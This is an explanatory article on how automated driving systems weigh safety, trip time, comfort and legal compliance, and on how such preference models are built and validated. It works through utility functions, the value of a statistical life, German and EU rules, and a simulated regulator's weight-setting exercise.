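# Modelling ethical and operational preferences for automated driving systems, and validating them with limited data

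## What has to be modelled and what has to be shown

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a road vehicle, either within stated conditions or everywhere. It continually sets the vehicle's speed and its distance from everything around it, and each setting trades off safety, journey time, comfort and compliance with traffic law. A preference model is a formal rule for ranking driving outcomes or trajectories from better to worse. Every ADS has one, whether its engineers wrote it down or left it implicit in the code. Validation means checking whether the vehicle's driving meets those preferences. This is hard mainly because serious crashes, the events that matter most, are rare.

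### Levels of automation and operating conditions

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary for driving automation from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The taxonomy sorts automation into six levels by which parts of driving the system takes over from the person.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
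|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who stays ready to drive | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

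Only levels 3 to 5 count as an ADS. At level 3, a person must take over driving when the system signals. At level 4, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, so everyone on board is a passenger. A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, so one car may have level 1 cruise control for the drive to the freeway and a level 3 traffic-jam feature for the freeway itself.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature. SAE International's examples include a freeway in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction, and a military base in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The maker declares both the level and the domain, and no road test can establish the level, because it describes an intended division of roles. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a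 plain-language guide to the same scheme, treats the two declarations together as a promise to the public, but they do not show that the vehicle performs as promised.

In November 2026 the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). It had stopped freeway rides in all its markets after California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

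### From perception to a trajectory

An ADS typically drives by repeating a series of computations many times a second. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and laser scanners to list nearby objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead or an oncoming car, with the type, position and speed of each. Prediction then estimates several possible movements for each road user over the next few seconds and assigns each movement a probability. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, for example, but she may swerve round a drain cover. Trajectory planning generates many candidate trajectories (paths with a time attached to every point), scores them using the preference model, and sends the best one to the steering, motor and brakes. Some developers train a single neural network to do several of these steps at once. The trade-offs then depend on the training data and the training objective, which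 makes them harder to identify.

Errors can enter at any link. Goodall (2014) points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle may classify a pedestrian correctly but wrongly predict whether she will step into the road. Extra caution doesn't solve this. Goodall describes a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into an empty turn lane at the last moment. Until she turns, her movement is identical to the start of a rear-end collision, and a car that took evasive action every time would itself be dangerous. At 100 km/h a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight, and nobody can predict all the surrounding traffic perfectly that far ahead. Any useful trip therefore carries some risk, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable and how to divide it among the people nearby.

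### Passing a cyclist

The routine manoeuvre of passing a cyclist illustrates the division between what has to be modelled and what has to be shown. In this hypothetical case, a two-way road has lanes 3.5 metres wide, and a cyclist rides near the right-hand edge with her left elbow one metre into the road. An automated car 1.9 metres wide comes up behind her. An oncoming car of the same width keeps to the middle of its lane, 0.8 metres from the centre line. The gap between the cyclist's elbow and the oncoming car is 3.3 metres, so the automated car would have 1.4 metres of free space to divide between its two sides as it passes.

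If the automated car stays just inside its lane, it leaves 0.6 metres of clearance to the cyclist and 0.8 to the oncoming car. If it moves 40 centimetres to the left, it leaves 1 metre to the cyclist and 0.4 to the oncoming car. The move lowers the cyclist's chance of injury and raises it for the people in both cars. It transfers this risk even when nobody is hurt, which is almost always the case.

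Speed works the same way. Suppose the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second and the car has to gain 20 metres on her to complete the pass. This takes four seconds if the car travels at 10 metres per second and two seconds if it travels at 15. If the oncoming car also travels at 15 metres per second, the gap between the two cars shrinks by 100 metres during the slow pass and by only 60 during the fast one. The fast pass leaves the oncoming driver more room, but the car passes the cyclist at twice the speed relative to her.

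The car could also wait, but waiting has drawbacks beyond the passenger's lost time. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed specialists about such a case in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. Some thought that a car waiting behind a cyclist would make her uncomfortable and frustrate the people around it. One remarked that a vehicle designed to avoid all risk might never move.

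Human drivers make this choice by feel, one case at a time, whereas software applies a policy across a whole fleet. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulator figures showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026. If each of those rides included one such pass, and a design change added one in ten million to the chance of a crash on each pass, a year at that pace would bring nearly two extra crashes.

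### The trolley problem and everyday risk

Much of the discussion of automated-vehicle ethics has started from the trolley problem, in which a person must decide whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. The Moral Machine, a large online survey, presented the public with similar dilemmas involving a car. Critics object that vehicles will hardly ever face such a choice. Goodall objects instead that the trolley problem is too easy, because it involves a single decision and the consequences of each option are known. A vehicle has to make a series of decisions with uncertain consequences, and its information about its surroundings is also uncertain.

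The trolley framing is still useful because it makes every outcome certain, leaving only the questions of whose harm counts and whether the number of deaths settles the matter. People react differently to pushing someone onto the track than to throwing a switch, even when the same number die, so they evidently care about more than the number of deaths. A planner mostly deals with small probabilities, choices of degree, and aims unrelated to harm, such as punctuality, and the everyday framing captures these.

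The trolley question remains. Goodall notes that software that minimised the expected cost of damage would hit a helmeted motorcyclist rather than one without a helmet, because the helmeted rider is less likely to suffer a costly brain injury. In ordinary driving, the same calculation would give the helmeted rider slightly less room on every pass, a bias that no single crash would reveal.

### Operational and ethical preferences

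Operational preferences concern the trip's duration, comfort, smoothness and energy use. Ethical preferences concern who is exposed to harm, and how much. The distinction is useful when listing objectives, but a planner cannot act on one kind at a time. For example, the clearance it leaves when passing a cyclist affects the passenger's arrival time and the sideways jerk she feels, and it also determines how much danger the cyclist and the oncoming driver each face.

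Suryana and colleagues provide some evidence that the two are closely connected. They interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry, and sorted the reasons the specialists gave for a vehicle's manoeuvres into 13 kinds, among them legal compliance, fairness, comfort and emissions. They then showed a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The passenger had to get to a meeting, a double yellow line forbade crossing, and the opposite lane was empty. Interviewees cited safety as a reason to follow, which avoids a risky manoeuvre, and as a reason to pass, which avoids a hold-up that could make the surrounding traffic less safe. Comfort also affected safety, since an uneasy passenger may take over the controls at a bad moment. Only one interviewee, a specialist in law, said outright that the car should stay behind, while several said that it should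 pass despite the line.

That last result deserves some caution. An empty lane has no oncoming driver to put at risk, so the interviewees' tolerance for crossing the line is weak evidence of what they would accept with a car coming. The group was also small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks and by referral.

The people with a stake in the outcome want different things. Passengers want to arrive on time, and they want to feel safe on the way; Caballero, Ríos Insua and Banks (2023), in *Decision support issues in automated driving systems*, warn that a system which ignores subjective and emotional factors risks its driver's distrust. The cyclist and the oncoming driver gain nothing from the passenger's punctuality. Makers need rides that customers will pay for and permission to go on offering them. Insurers pay for damage, and a planner tuned to claims costs alone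 would run straight into the helmet problem. (Suryana and colleagues leave insurers and regulators to future work.)

Regulators may object to driving that has hurt nobody. When Waymo's cars entered a closed stretch of US 101 in November 2026, the company stressed that there had been no injuries or collisions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles still called Waymo's freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety. Both statements can be true, because the company was reporting whether harm had occurred, while the department was assessing risk.

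### Expected utility

The commonest way to turn such preferences into a decision is expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. For each available action, the planner multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose each second of delay counts as −1 and an injury to anyone as −50 million. The car can pass the cyclist now, while the oncoming car is still near, or wait ten seconds and pass on a clear road. The probabilities are again invented.

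| Action | Delay | Chance of an injury | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass now | 0 seconds | 5 in 10 million | −25 |
| Wait, then pass | 10 seconds | 1 in 10 million | −10 − 5 = −15 |

Waiting scores higher, so the car waits. If an injury is instead scored at −20 million, passing immediately scores −10 and waiting scores −12, so the car pulls out. The choice switches at −25 million, where the ten-second delay exactly offsets the extra four-in-ten-million chance of injury from passing immediately. The two cases differ only in a weight, the number that sets how much one kind of loss counts against another. Whoever chose that weight made an ethical decision, though they may have thought of it as tuning.

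The calculation also counts injuries without distinguishing who suffers them. If moving 40 centimetres to the left shifted a one-in-ten-million chance of injury from the cyclist to the oncoming driver, the total would stay the same and the two trajectories would tie. Goodall makes this criticism of utilitarian methods in general, because they maximise a collective benefit and can leave one group worse off every time. He contrasts them with radiation protection, which combines overall optimisation with a dose limit for each individual.

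### Two questions for validation

The preference model may fail to express what people want, because its weights are wrong or it omits something they care about. The vehicle may also fail to behave as the model prescribes, because a sensor missed a cyclist or a prediction was poor. Either failure can occur without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

It is often hard to tell from outside whether a car's preferences or its behaviour was at fault. Popa reports two incidents behind the California order. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure, and a day later another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Hardly anyone would write a preference model that favours driving into a work zone, so the first incident was almost certainly a failure of behaviour. In the second, the software may have failed to recognise what the patrol cars were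 doing, or it may have recognised it but had no strong preference for staying behind them. The ban will last until Waymo gives the department enough evidence that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which raises the question of how much evidence is enough.

Evidence for the first question comes mostly from the choices and judgements people make when researchers ask them. Evidence for the second comes from driving and is usually a rate, which is the number of events divided by the exposure. Exposure is the distance driven or the number of encounters in which the event could have happened. For example, four collisions in two million kilometres is a rate of two per million kilometres.

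That figure depends partly on chance. The same cars on the same roads could easily have had two collisions, or seven. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that allows for this chance variation. For four collisions in two million kilometres, the standard calculation for rare, independent events gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 5.1 per million kilometres, a tenfold spread. Forty collisions in twenty million kilometres give the same rate, but the interval narrows to about 1.4 to 2.7. "95%" means that if analysts repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval allows only for chance, so if the cars drove mostly in dry weather, or the operator missed some of the minor collisions, the true rate on ordinary roads may lie well outside it.

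## Listing the objectives and choosing how to measure them

A planner can trade off only what its engineers have told it to measure, so they begin by listing objectives and attributes. An objective is something the driving should achieve or avoid, such as a short trip or injuries. An attribute is the quantity that measures it, such as minutes or the number of people hurt. In *Towards Acceptance of Automated Driving Systems*, Jamson, Risvas and colleagues include both lists among the choices that determine a utility function's ethical stance, along with its weights and mathematical form.

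### The objectives tree

*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) arranges objectives in a tree, with three broad ones at the top and 11 narrower ones below. Any party with a stake in an ADS, from passengers to governments, could adapt the list.

| Top level | Lower objective | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Low fuel consumption | Money |
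| | Short trip | Time, money |
| | Little discomfort for driver and passengers | Rating scale, movement of the vehicle |
| Safety | Few injuries | Number injured, number in hospital |
| | Few deaths | Number killed, or a money value for them |
| | Respect for life | Probability of death or injury |
| | Little damage to the ADS | Money |
| | Little damage to infrastructure | Money |
| | Little environmental harm, local and global | Money, emissions |
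| Reputation | Little harm to the maker's reputation | Rating scale, media coverage |
| | Little harm to public perceptions | Rating scale, media coverage |

The objectives about injuries, deaths and respect for life each come in two versions, one for people inside the vehicle and one for people outside it. A user of the tree therefore has to decide whether to treat the two groups alike or favour one of them.

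*Matemáticas y vehículos autónomos* (Ríos Insua and Naveiro, 2023) describes how the tree of objectives was built. The team reviewed the transport literature, grouped the objectives with a mind map, arranged them in levels and presented the result to an outside panel of experts. A model does not have to include every objective in the tree. In their own simulations, the researchers used only trip duration and harm to people inside and outside the vehicle.

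An expert panel catches bad entries more easily than it notices missing ones. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names or warned that some objectives were missing. Comparing the tree with a list made by other people also helps to find missing objectives. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, drafted a list from the ethics literature and agency reports, revised it with 19 experts, and ended with 13 harms and eight benefits. Their list includes less walkable cities, time spent isolated from others, drivers' lost jobs and the difficulties of older people who lose their licences because of poor sight, none of which is in the tree.

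Most of that difference arises because the 19 experts were judging whole policies for introducing automated vehicles, while a planner chooses between trajectories. An objective belongs in the planner's list only if those choices can affect it, which rules out the number of taxi drivers who keep their jobs.

By that test, the tree's more serious gap is that it has no entry for traffic law. Some of the specialists Suryana and colleagues interviewed saw obeying the law as a duty to society, and one saw it as part of being a predictable "good driver". Their idea of fairness included equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable road users. The tree's split between inside and outside captures this only crudely, because it counts both a cyclist and the driver of a two-tonne car as "outside".

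### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

A natural attribute measures the objective directly in commonly understood units, such as minutes for trip duration. Where no such unit exists, analysts can build a scale, called a constructed attribute. Caballero and colleagues cite one such scale, the "disco-scale" for discomfort in automated vehicles. A proxy attribute measures something else that tends to go along with the objective. A proxy for discomfort might be jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which the car can compute for every candidate trajectory without asking passengers.

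Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say that a good attribute is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Proxies are usually more operational, because the data exist, but less direct. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a passenger whose driver brakes later than she would like. She is briefly frightened because she doesn't know whether the driver has seen the hazard. Measuring jerk would not capture her fear, since the car has not yet begun to slow. Passenger ratings would, but self-reports are biased and a survey after every ride is a nuisance. Knox and colleagues ask whether repeat use of the service would be a better measure.

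Anyone who weights a proxy must also guess how closely it follows the real objective. For example, a person asked how many minutes she would give up to avoid one hard jolt must first work out how unpleasant the jolt would be. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) addresses this problem, which the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa had raised a decade earlier.

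Even an attribute that looks natural can misrepresent preferences. For example, the share of the route completed is a poor measure of progress towards the destination, because half a journey is seldom worth half as much as a whole one. Knox and colleagues would much rather use a car that finishes half its trips and never starts the others than one that always stops exactly halfway, although both complete 50% of the route on average.

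### Measuring harm to people

The simplest measure of harm is a count of the people injured. It is easy to understand and to check afterwards, but it puts a bruise on a par with a broken spine, so analysts often add a constructed scale of severity. A count also comes too late for a planner, which has to compare trajectories before anybody has been hurt. It needs a predicted probability of injury, which it gets in two steps:

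probability of injury = probability of a collision × probability of injury if the collision happens

The last factor depends heavily on impact speed and on who is hit. Analysts commonly estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve to crash records:

P(injury at speed v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

The constant *b* sets how steeply the risk rises with speed, and the constant *a* shifts the curve for each type of road user. In this example, *b* = 0.1 per km/h, and *a* is −5 for a pedestrian and −8 for someone in a car. These constants are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

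| Chance of serious injury in a collision | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 12% | 50% |
| Car occupant | 0.7% | 4.7% |

Braking from 50 to 30 km/h before impact reduces the pedestrian's risk by 38 percentage points and the car occupant's by only four. A planner that only counted collisions would treat the two speeds as equal for both people. However, a risk curve fitted to crash records can overstate the danger at low speed, because the records tend to leave out minor collisions in which no one was badly hurt.

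The tree's "respect for life" objective uses probability differently, to record that the vehicle put somebody in danger even if no harm resulted.

### Putting a price on risk

To compare injuries with minutes or fuel, a planner needs a common unit, and governments already use money. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, scaled up to one death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the current US figure, for a base year of 2025, according to the March 2026 version of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains the department's policy for putting comparable values on injuries.

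Suppose that passing a cyclist at once, instead of waiting ten seconds, adds one in ten million to the chance that she is killed. The conversion is short:

$14,200,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $1.42

If the passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (an assumed figure), a ten-second delay costs about 5.6 cents. Waiting is clearly the better choice, and the car would stay behind the cyclist for up to four and a quarter minutes before the delay outweighed the risk.

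Knox and colleagues find this approach promising because attributes in the same currency can be added without separate weights. However, the prices used to convert the attributes still act as weights, and they hide several things.

The most important difference is that the value of a statistical life comes from what people would give up to reduce their own risk, whereas here the passenger saves the time and the cyclist bears the risk. The calculation gives $1.42 whether or not the cyclist would agree to the exchange.

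The price also changes with inflation and income. The department's figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, so a planner still using it would accept 56% more risk for the same saving than one using the current figure.

Analysts must also decide whether to assign every life the same monetary value. In guidance issued in 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued the life of anyone under 18 at $26 million, twice the value for an adult, for part of its analyses. It withdrew the guidance in a Federal Register (2026) notice, objecting that the underlying report rested on only four studies of what people said they would pay, and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. It also cited the outcry in 2003 when the Environmental Protection Agency discounted the lives of people over 65. American agencies generally apply one figure to all ages, a choice based at least as much on equality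 as on evidence about willingness to pay.

### Missing and redundant attributes

Leaving an attribute out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a utility function rewards progress but ignores passenger experience, so the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. The tree also has no entry for traffic law. If two trajectories are equally safe and one saves a second by crossing a double yellow line, a planner built on the tree alone will choose the illegal one. A developer can avoid this by ruling out illegal trajectories in advance, but then the list no longer describes all of the vehicle's preferences.

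The law is hard to add as an attribute because penalties include fines, hours spent with police and courts, and occasionally prison, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Penalties also leave out the harm a violation does to everyone else.

Including too many attributes can distort choices as well. Knox and colleagues describe a function with one penalty for collisions and another for repairs to the automated car, so crash damage to that car is counted twice. Suppose the car must either scrape a wall, causing $3,000 of damage to itself, or clip a fence, which would cost the fence's owner $5,000 and leave the car undamaged.

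| | Collision penalty | Repair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape the wall | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Clip the fence | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

The car clips the fence, although the wall would have been $2,000 cheaper. Removing either penalty would leave a gap, since only the collision penalty covers harm to other people and only the repair cost covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car itself, and then dropping the damage to the car, which the repair cost already covers.

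Some objectives in the tree overlap in this way if all of them are used. When only one person is at risk, the expected number of deaths equals the probability of a death, so "few deaths" and "respect for life" count the same risk twice. The overlap with reputation is subtler. If its attribute is media coverage, a crash that makes the news counts for more than an equally bad one that doesn't, and the planner gives extra protection to newsworthy victims.

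### What law and official guidance allow

Germany has gone furthest in specifying what an automated vehicle may not take into account. Its national ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. One rule, quoted by Dubljevic and colleagues, is that "protection of individuals takes precedence over all utilitarian considerations". Another prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. The commission also forbade offsetting victims against one another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Dubljevic and colleagues criticise the code for not explaining how to implement it.

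Part of it became law in 2021, when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act. When some harm is unavoidable, a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid choosing between risks to different people's lives, it may not weight them by personal characteristics. The European Union adopted nearly the same ban in its 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, and added that protecting people outside the vehicle must not rank below protecting those inside. Modellers therefore can no longer freely choose the tree's split between people inside and outside the vehicle for vehicles under that regulation.

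Road-user type, by contrast, may have to affect how a vehicle behaves. In its *20 Recommendations* of 2020, a European Commission expert group asked manufacturers and policymakers to redress inequalities in vulnerability, which may require a vehicle to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists so that they get the same level of protection as everyone else. It also said that testing on open roads must not put road users' lives in danger.

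A developer may thus use one injury curve for pedestrians and another for car occupants, but age is a harder case. Older people are more easily injured, so a curve that included age would predict harm better, but it would also let a forbidden feature influence the choice of whom to endanger. Slowing down near a school because children run into the road seems acceptable, since age is then used to predict movement and not to value lives. Helmet use is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden. Goodall used it to show how minimising costs can penalise careful riders, and the German and EU texts do not mention it. Both bans also concern unavoidable choices between lives, and it is unclear how far they apply to the small risks of an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre.

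### Leaving moral attributes out

Some of this difficulty would disappear if the list left out ethics. In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) make much of the case for leaving it out. They argue that machines make no ethical decisions, because a computer runs algorithms on symbols that mean nothing to it and because dignity and justice cannot be reduced to parameters. In normal driving, the vehicle can satisfy every road user's claim to safety at once. The remaining task looks like product safety. The vehicle's designer would minimise physical harm, as the designer of a power tool would, and leave ethics to the people who decide on matters such as transparency and privacy.

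Evans and colleagues do not stop there, and their own reply is persuasive. They imagine a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, yet it discriminates, and its designers have to prevent that. A vehicle is in the same position when one person's safety comes at another's expense. Product safety calls for less harm in total and contains no rule for sharing out what is left, so somebody has to supply one. (One of the rules they offer as an example, that child pedestrians should always come before passengers, would probably be illegal in Germany where lives were at stake on both sides.)

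Confining the problem to abnormal conditions, such as unavoidable collisions and risky manoeuvres, is less convincing. The 40-centimetre move away from the cyclist happens in ordinary driving. She and the oncoming driver may both be acceptably safe, but neither is perfectly safe, and the planner still has to choose how far to move. Leaving out any attribute for who bears the risk is itself a moral position.

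## Combining the objectives in a utility function

One trajectory past a cyclist may be quicker and another smoother. To choose between them, the planner has to combine travel time, smoothness and risk of injury into a single number. Multiattribute utility theory provides formulas for this. The method is much older than automated cars. By the time of the short survey *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975), analysts had used it to site airports and power plants and to choose medical treatments.

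### Adding the objectives up

The simplest formula is a weighted sum. The analyst puts each attribute on its own scale, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds:

u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where the weights add up to 1

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for trip duration, 0.1 for the safety of people inside the vehicle and 0.8 for the safety of people outside, and that one injury is the worst level for each safety attribute. A trip that injures nobody but has half the maximum delay scores 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.95. A trip with no delay that injures a cyclist scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2.

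The sum suits only people whose preferences are additively independent, meaning that they compare gambles by looking at the probabilities for each attribute separately and do not care which results occur together. A choice between two ways a car could respond to a hazard can test for this property. Braking in a straight line has a 50% chance of injuring both the passenger and a cyclist, and a 50% chance of injuring neither. Swerving is certain to injure exactly one of them, with an equal chance for each. Both people face a 50% chance of injury either way, so a sum over their safety scores the manoeuvres equally, whatever the weights.

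Many people would not be indifferent. Some would brake because everyone might escape injury, and others would swerve to rule out a double injury. The additive form cannot represent either preference.

### When the objectives interact

The multiplicative form makes room for both groups:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

The *k*s do the work of weights but no longer have to add up to 1. The constant *K* follows from them, because *u* must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. With two attributes the formula reduces to:

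u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

The last term is the interaction. If the *k*s add up to 1, it is zero and the function reduces to the weighted sum. Here are the two manoeuvres again, with the same *k* for the passenger and the cyclist.

| Value of each *k* | Brake (both hurt or neither) | Swerve (exactly one hurt) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Brake |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
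| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Swerve |

The multiplicative form needs two weaker conditions. Under mutual preferential independence, the rate at which someone would exchange some attributes for others does not depend on the level of the rest. Under mutual utility independence, her choices between gambles over some attributes do not depend on the level of the rest either. Jamson and colleagues think that most parties' preferences will naturally satisfy both conditions, so they recommend this form.

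A passenger's exchange rate between time and fuel can depend on the injury attribute. On an ordinary trip, she might give up two minutes to save a little fuel, but if someone in the car is bleeding, she would use the whole tank to save those two minutes. One solution is to use different utility functions in different situations. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021) expect something similar in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, since higher speed is usually worth more on a highway than in a residential area. But using different functions means someone has to justify each change of weights and say exactly when it takes effect.

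Ríos Insua and Naveiro associate the multiplicative form with teleological ethics, which judges actions by their results. In this form, a duty that holds regardless of results, such as never crossing a double line, can only be included as another penalty, which a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh.

### Aversion to risk

A planner may also care about how widely the possible results are spread. In their lane-change model, Ríos Insua and Naveiro use constant absolute risk aversion applied to a sum of consequences. For a total weighted harm *h*, a function of this type is:

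u = −e^(ρh), where h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

The coefficient ρ sets how strong the aversion is. With ρ = 1, one unit of harm for certain scores −e, or −2.7, and an even chance of zero or two units scores −(1 + e²)/2, or −4.2. The planner therefore chooses the certain harm, even though both options have the same expected harm. It would accept up to 1.43 units for certain to avoid the gamble.

"Constant" means that adding the same amount of harm to every option never changes the choice. For example, if both options delay the passenger by an extra minute, both scores grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

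When *h* counts people, ρ is an ethical setting. With ρ = 1, two injuries in one crash are 3.7 times as bad as one injury; with ρ = 0.1, they are 2.1 times as bad. With either value, the planner prefers risking two separate crashes with one victim each to risking a single crash with two, so it gives two cyclists riding together more protection than the same two riding separately. The harms are added inside the exponent, but the exponential of a sum is a product, so the function belongs to the multiplicative family and would lead the planner to choose the swerve.

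### What a weight means

A weight measures the value of moving an attribute from its worst level to its best. Whether a weight of 0.8 for people outside the vehicle is protective therefore depends on the ranges of the attributes.

Suppose trip duration has a weight of 0.1 and a range of 60 seconds of delay. A 30-second wait then lowers utility by 0.05. If outside safety has a weight of 0.8, worsening it by one sixteenth of its range (0.05/0.8) lowers utility by the same amount. That can be a very large or a very small increase in risk, depending on the range chosen for outside safety.

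| Range of the outside-safety attribute | Added risk to a cyclist that the car accepts to avoid a 30-second wait |
|---|---|
| From no injury to one certain injury | 1 in 16 |
| Chance of injury from 0 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Chance of injury from 0 to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 160 million |

The car in the first row should not be allowed on the road, even though the weights are the same in all three rows. If the worst level is a certain death, sensible weights look very lopsided. With a statistical life valued at $14.2 million (the US government's figure) and an hour of the passenger's time at $20, the weight on a minute of delay would have to be about 2 in 100 million.

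Equal weights for people inside and outside the vehicle, which Ríos Insua and Naveiro describe as an egalitarian stance, treat everyone equally only if the two attributes have the same range. Suppose the inside attribute runs from zero to four injured, because the car has four seats, and the outside attribute from zero to twenty, because the car may pass a crowded bus stop. Equal weights then make each passenger count as much as five pedestrians. To count everyone equally, an analyst must give the outside attribute five times the weight of the inside one.

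### A regulator sets the weights

Caballero and colleagues tested their framework in a simulated driving environment, partly to show how it could help policymakers. In one exercise, the only objectives are trip duration, safety inside the vehicle and safety outside it. A regulator starts with a limit on harm and looks for weights on these objectives that keep the vehicle within it. The mean number of injuries plus two standard deviations must not exceed 1.4 over a stated distance, and the same measure for deaths must not exceed 0.25. The limits treat people inside and outside the vehicle alike.

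Adding two standard deviations to the mean makes the limits much stricter than they look. If injuries and deaths occurred independently and at a steady rate, the variance over any distance would equal the mean, *m*, and the condition for deaths would be m + 2√m ≤ 0.25. The mean could then be at most 0.014 deaths and, by the same calculation, 0.30 injuries. Jamson and colleagues, who retell the exercise, give the distance only as "X kms", but the limits' strictness depends on it. If the regulator doubled both the distance and the limits, the permitted death rate per kilometre would rise by about 80%, because chance variation is proportionally smaller over a longer distance.

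With a weight of 0.1 on the safety of people inside the vehicle, the simulated vehicle broke the limits whenever the weight on trip duration was 0.2 or more. It stayed within the limits at a duration weight of 0.1, so the regulator adopted that combination as an industry standard. A manufacturer then tried to win customers by raising the weight on inside safety from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowering the weight on the safety of people outside by the same amount, leaving the duration weight unchanged.

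| Setting | Trip duration | Inside safety | Outside safety | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's standard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| More weight on time | 0.2 or more | 0.1 | 0.7 or less | No |
| Manufacturer | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | No |

Ríos Insua and Naveiro list the standard in a different order, with 0.1 for inside safety, 0.1 for outside safety and 0.8 for trip duration. This must be a slip, because a duration weight of 0.8 is far above the level that fails, and the manufacturer could not have taken 0.6 from an outside-safety weight of 0.1.

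The limits count everyone equally, but they surprisingly led to a standard that gives the safety of people outside the vehicle eight times the weight of passengers' safety. This is partly because the search held the weight on inside safety at 0.1, so any weight the regulator took from trip duration went to outside safety. An equal split of 0.45 each lies between the two inside-safety weights in the exercise, 0.1 and 0.7, and might also have passed. The exercise found one acceptable setting but did not show that it was the fairest or the safest.

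Jamson and colleagues also see a use in court. If a vehicle with the manufacturer's weights injures someone, investigators can simulate those weights and, if they break the limits, reasonably hold the manufacturer liable. An owner who adjusted the weights beyond their legal range could be liable in the same way. Such a simulation is good evidence that a setting causes too much harm overall, but weaker evidence about a particular crash, which might have happened under the standard weights too. To find out, investigators would have to replay that crash with both settings.

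A standard that fixed only the weights would also be easy to evade. A manufacturer could keep the weights at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 but narrow the range of trip duration from 60 seconds to six, which would make every second of delay count ten times as much. The regulator would also have to fix the attributes and their ranges, or enforce the limits on harm directly.

### Changing lanes beside a human driver

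The regulator's exercise requires only the ADS's own preferences, but outcomes in traffic also depend on other people's. Ríos Insua and Naveiro model an automated car that has reason to move into an adjacent lane occupied by a human driver. The automated car acts first by changing lane, staying in its lane, or making an emergency manoeuvre. The human sees this and accelerates, slows down or changes lane. The result is a major accident with deaths in both vehicles, a minor accident, a safe interaction, or the death of any pedestrians in the path of the emergency manoeuvre.

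The car's utility function covers eight quantities: injuries, deaths and vehicle damage on each side, pedestrian deaths, and its own speed. The expected utility of an action *a* is a sum over the state of the road, the human's response and the result *s*:

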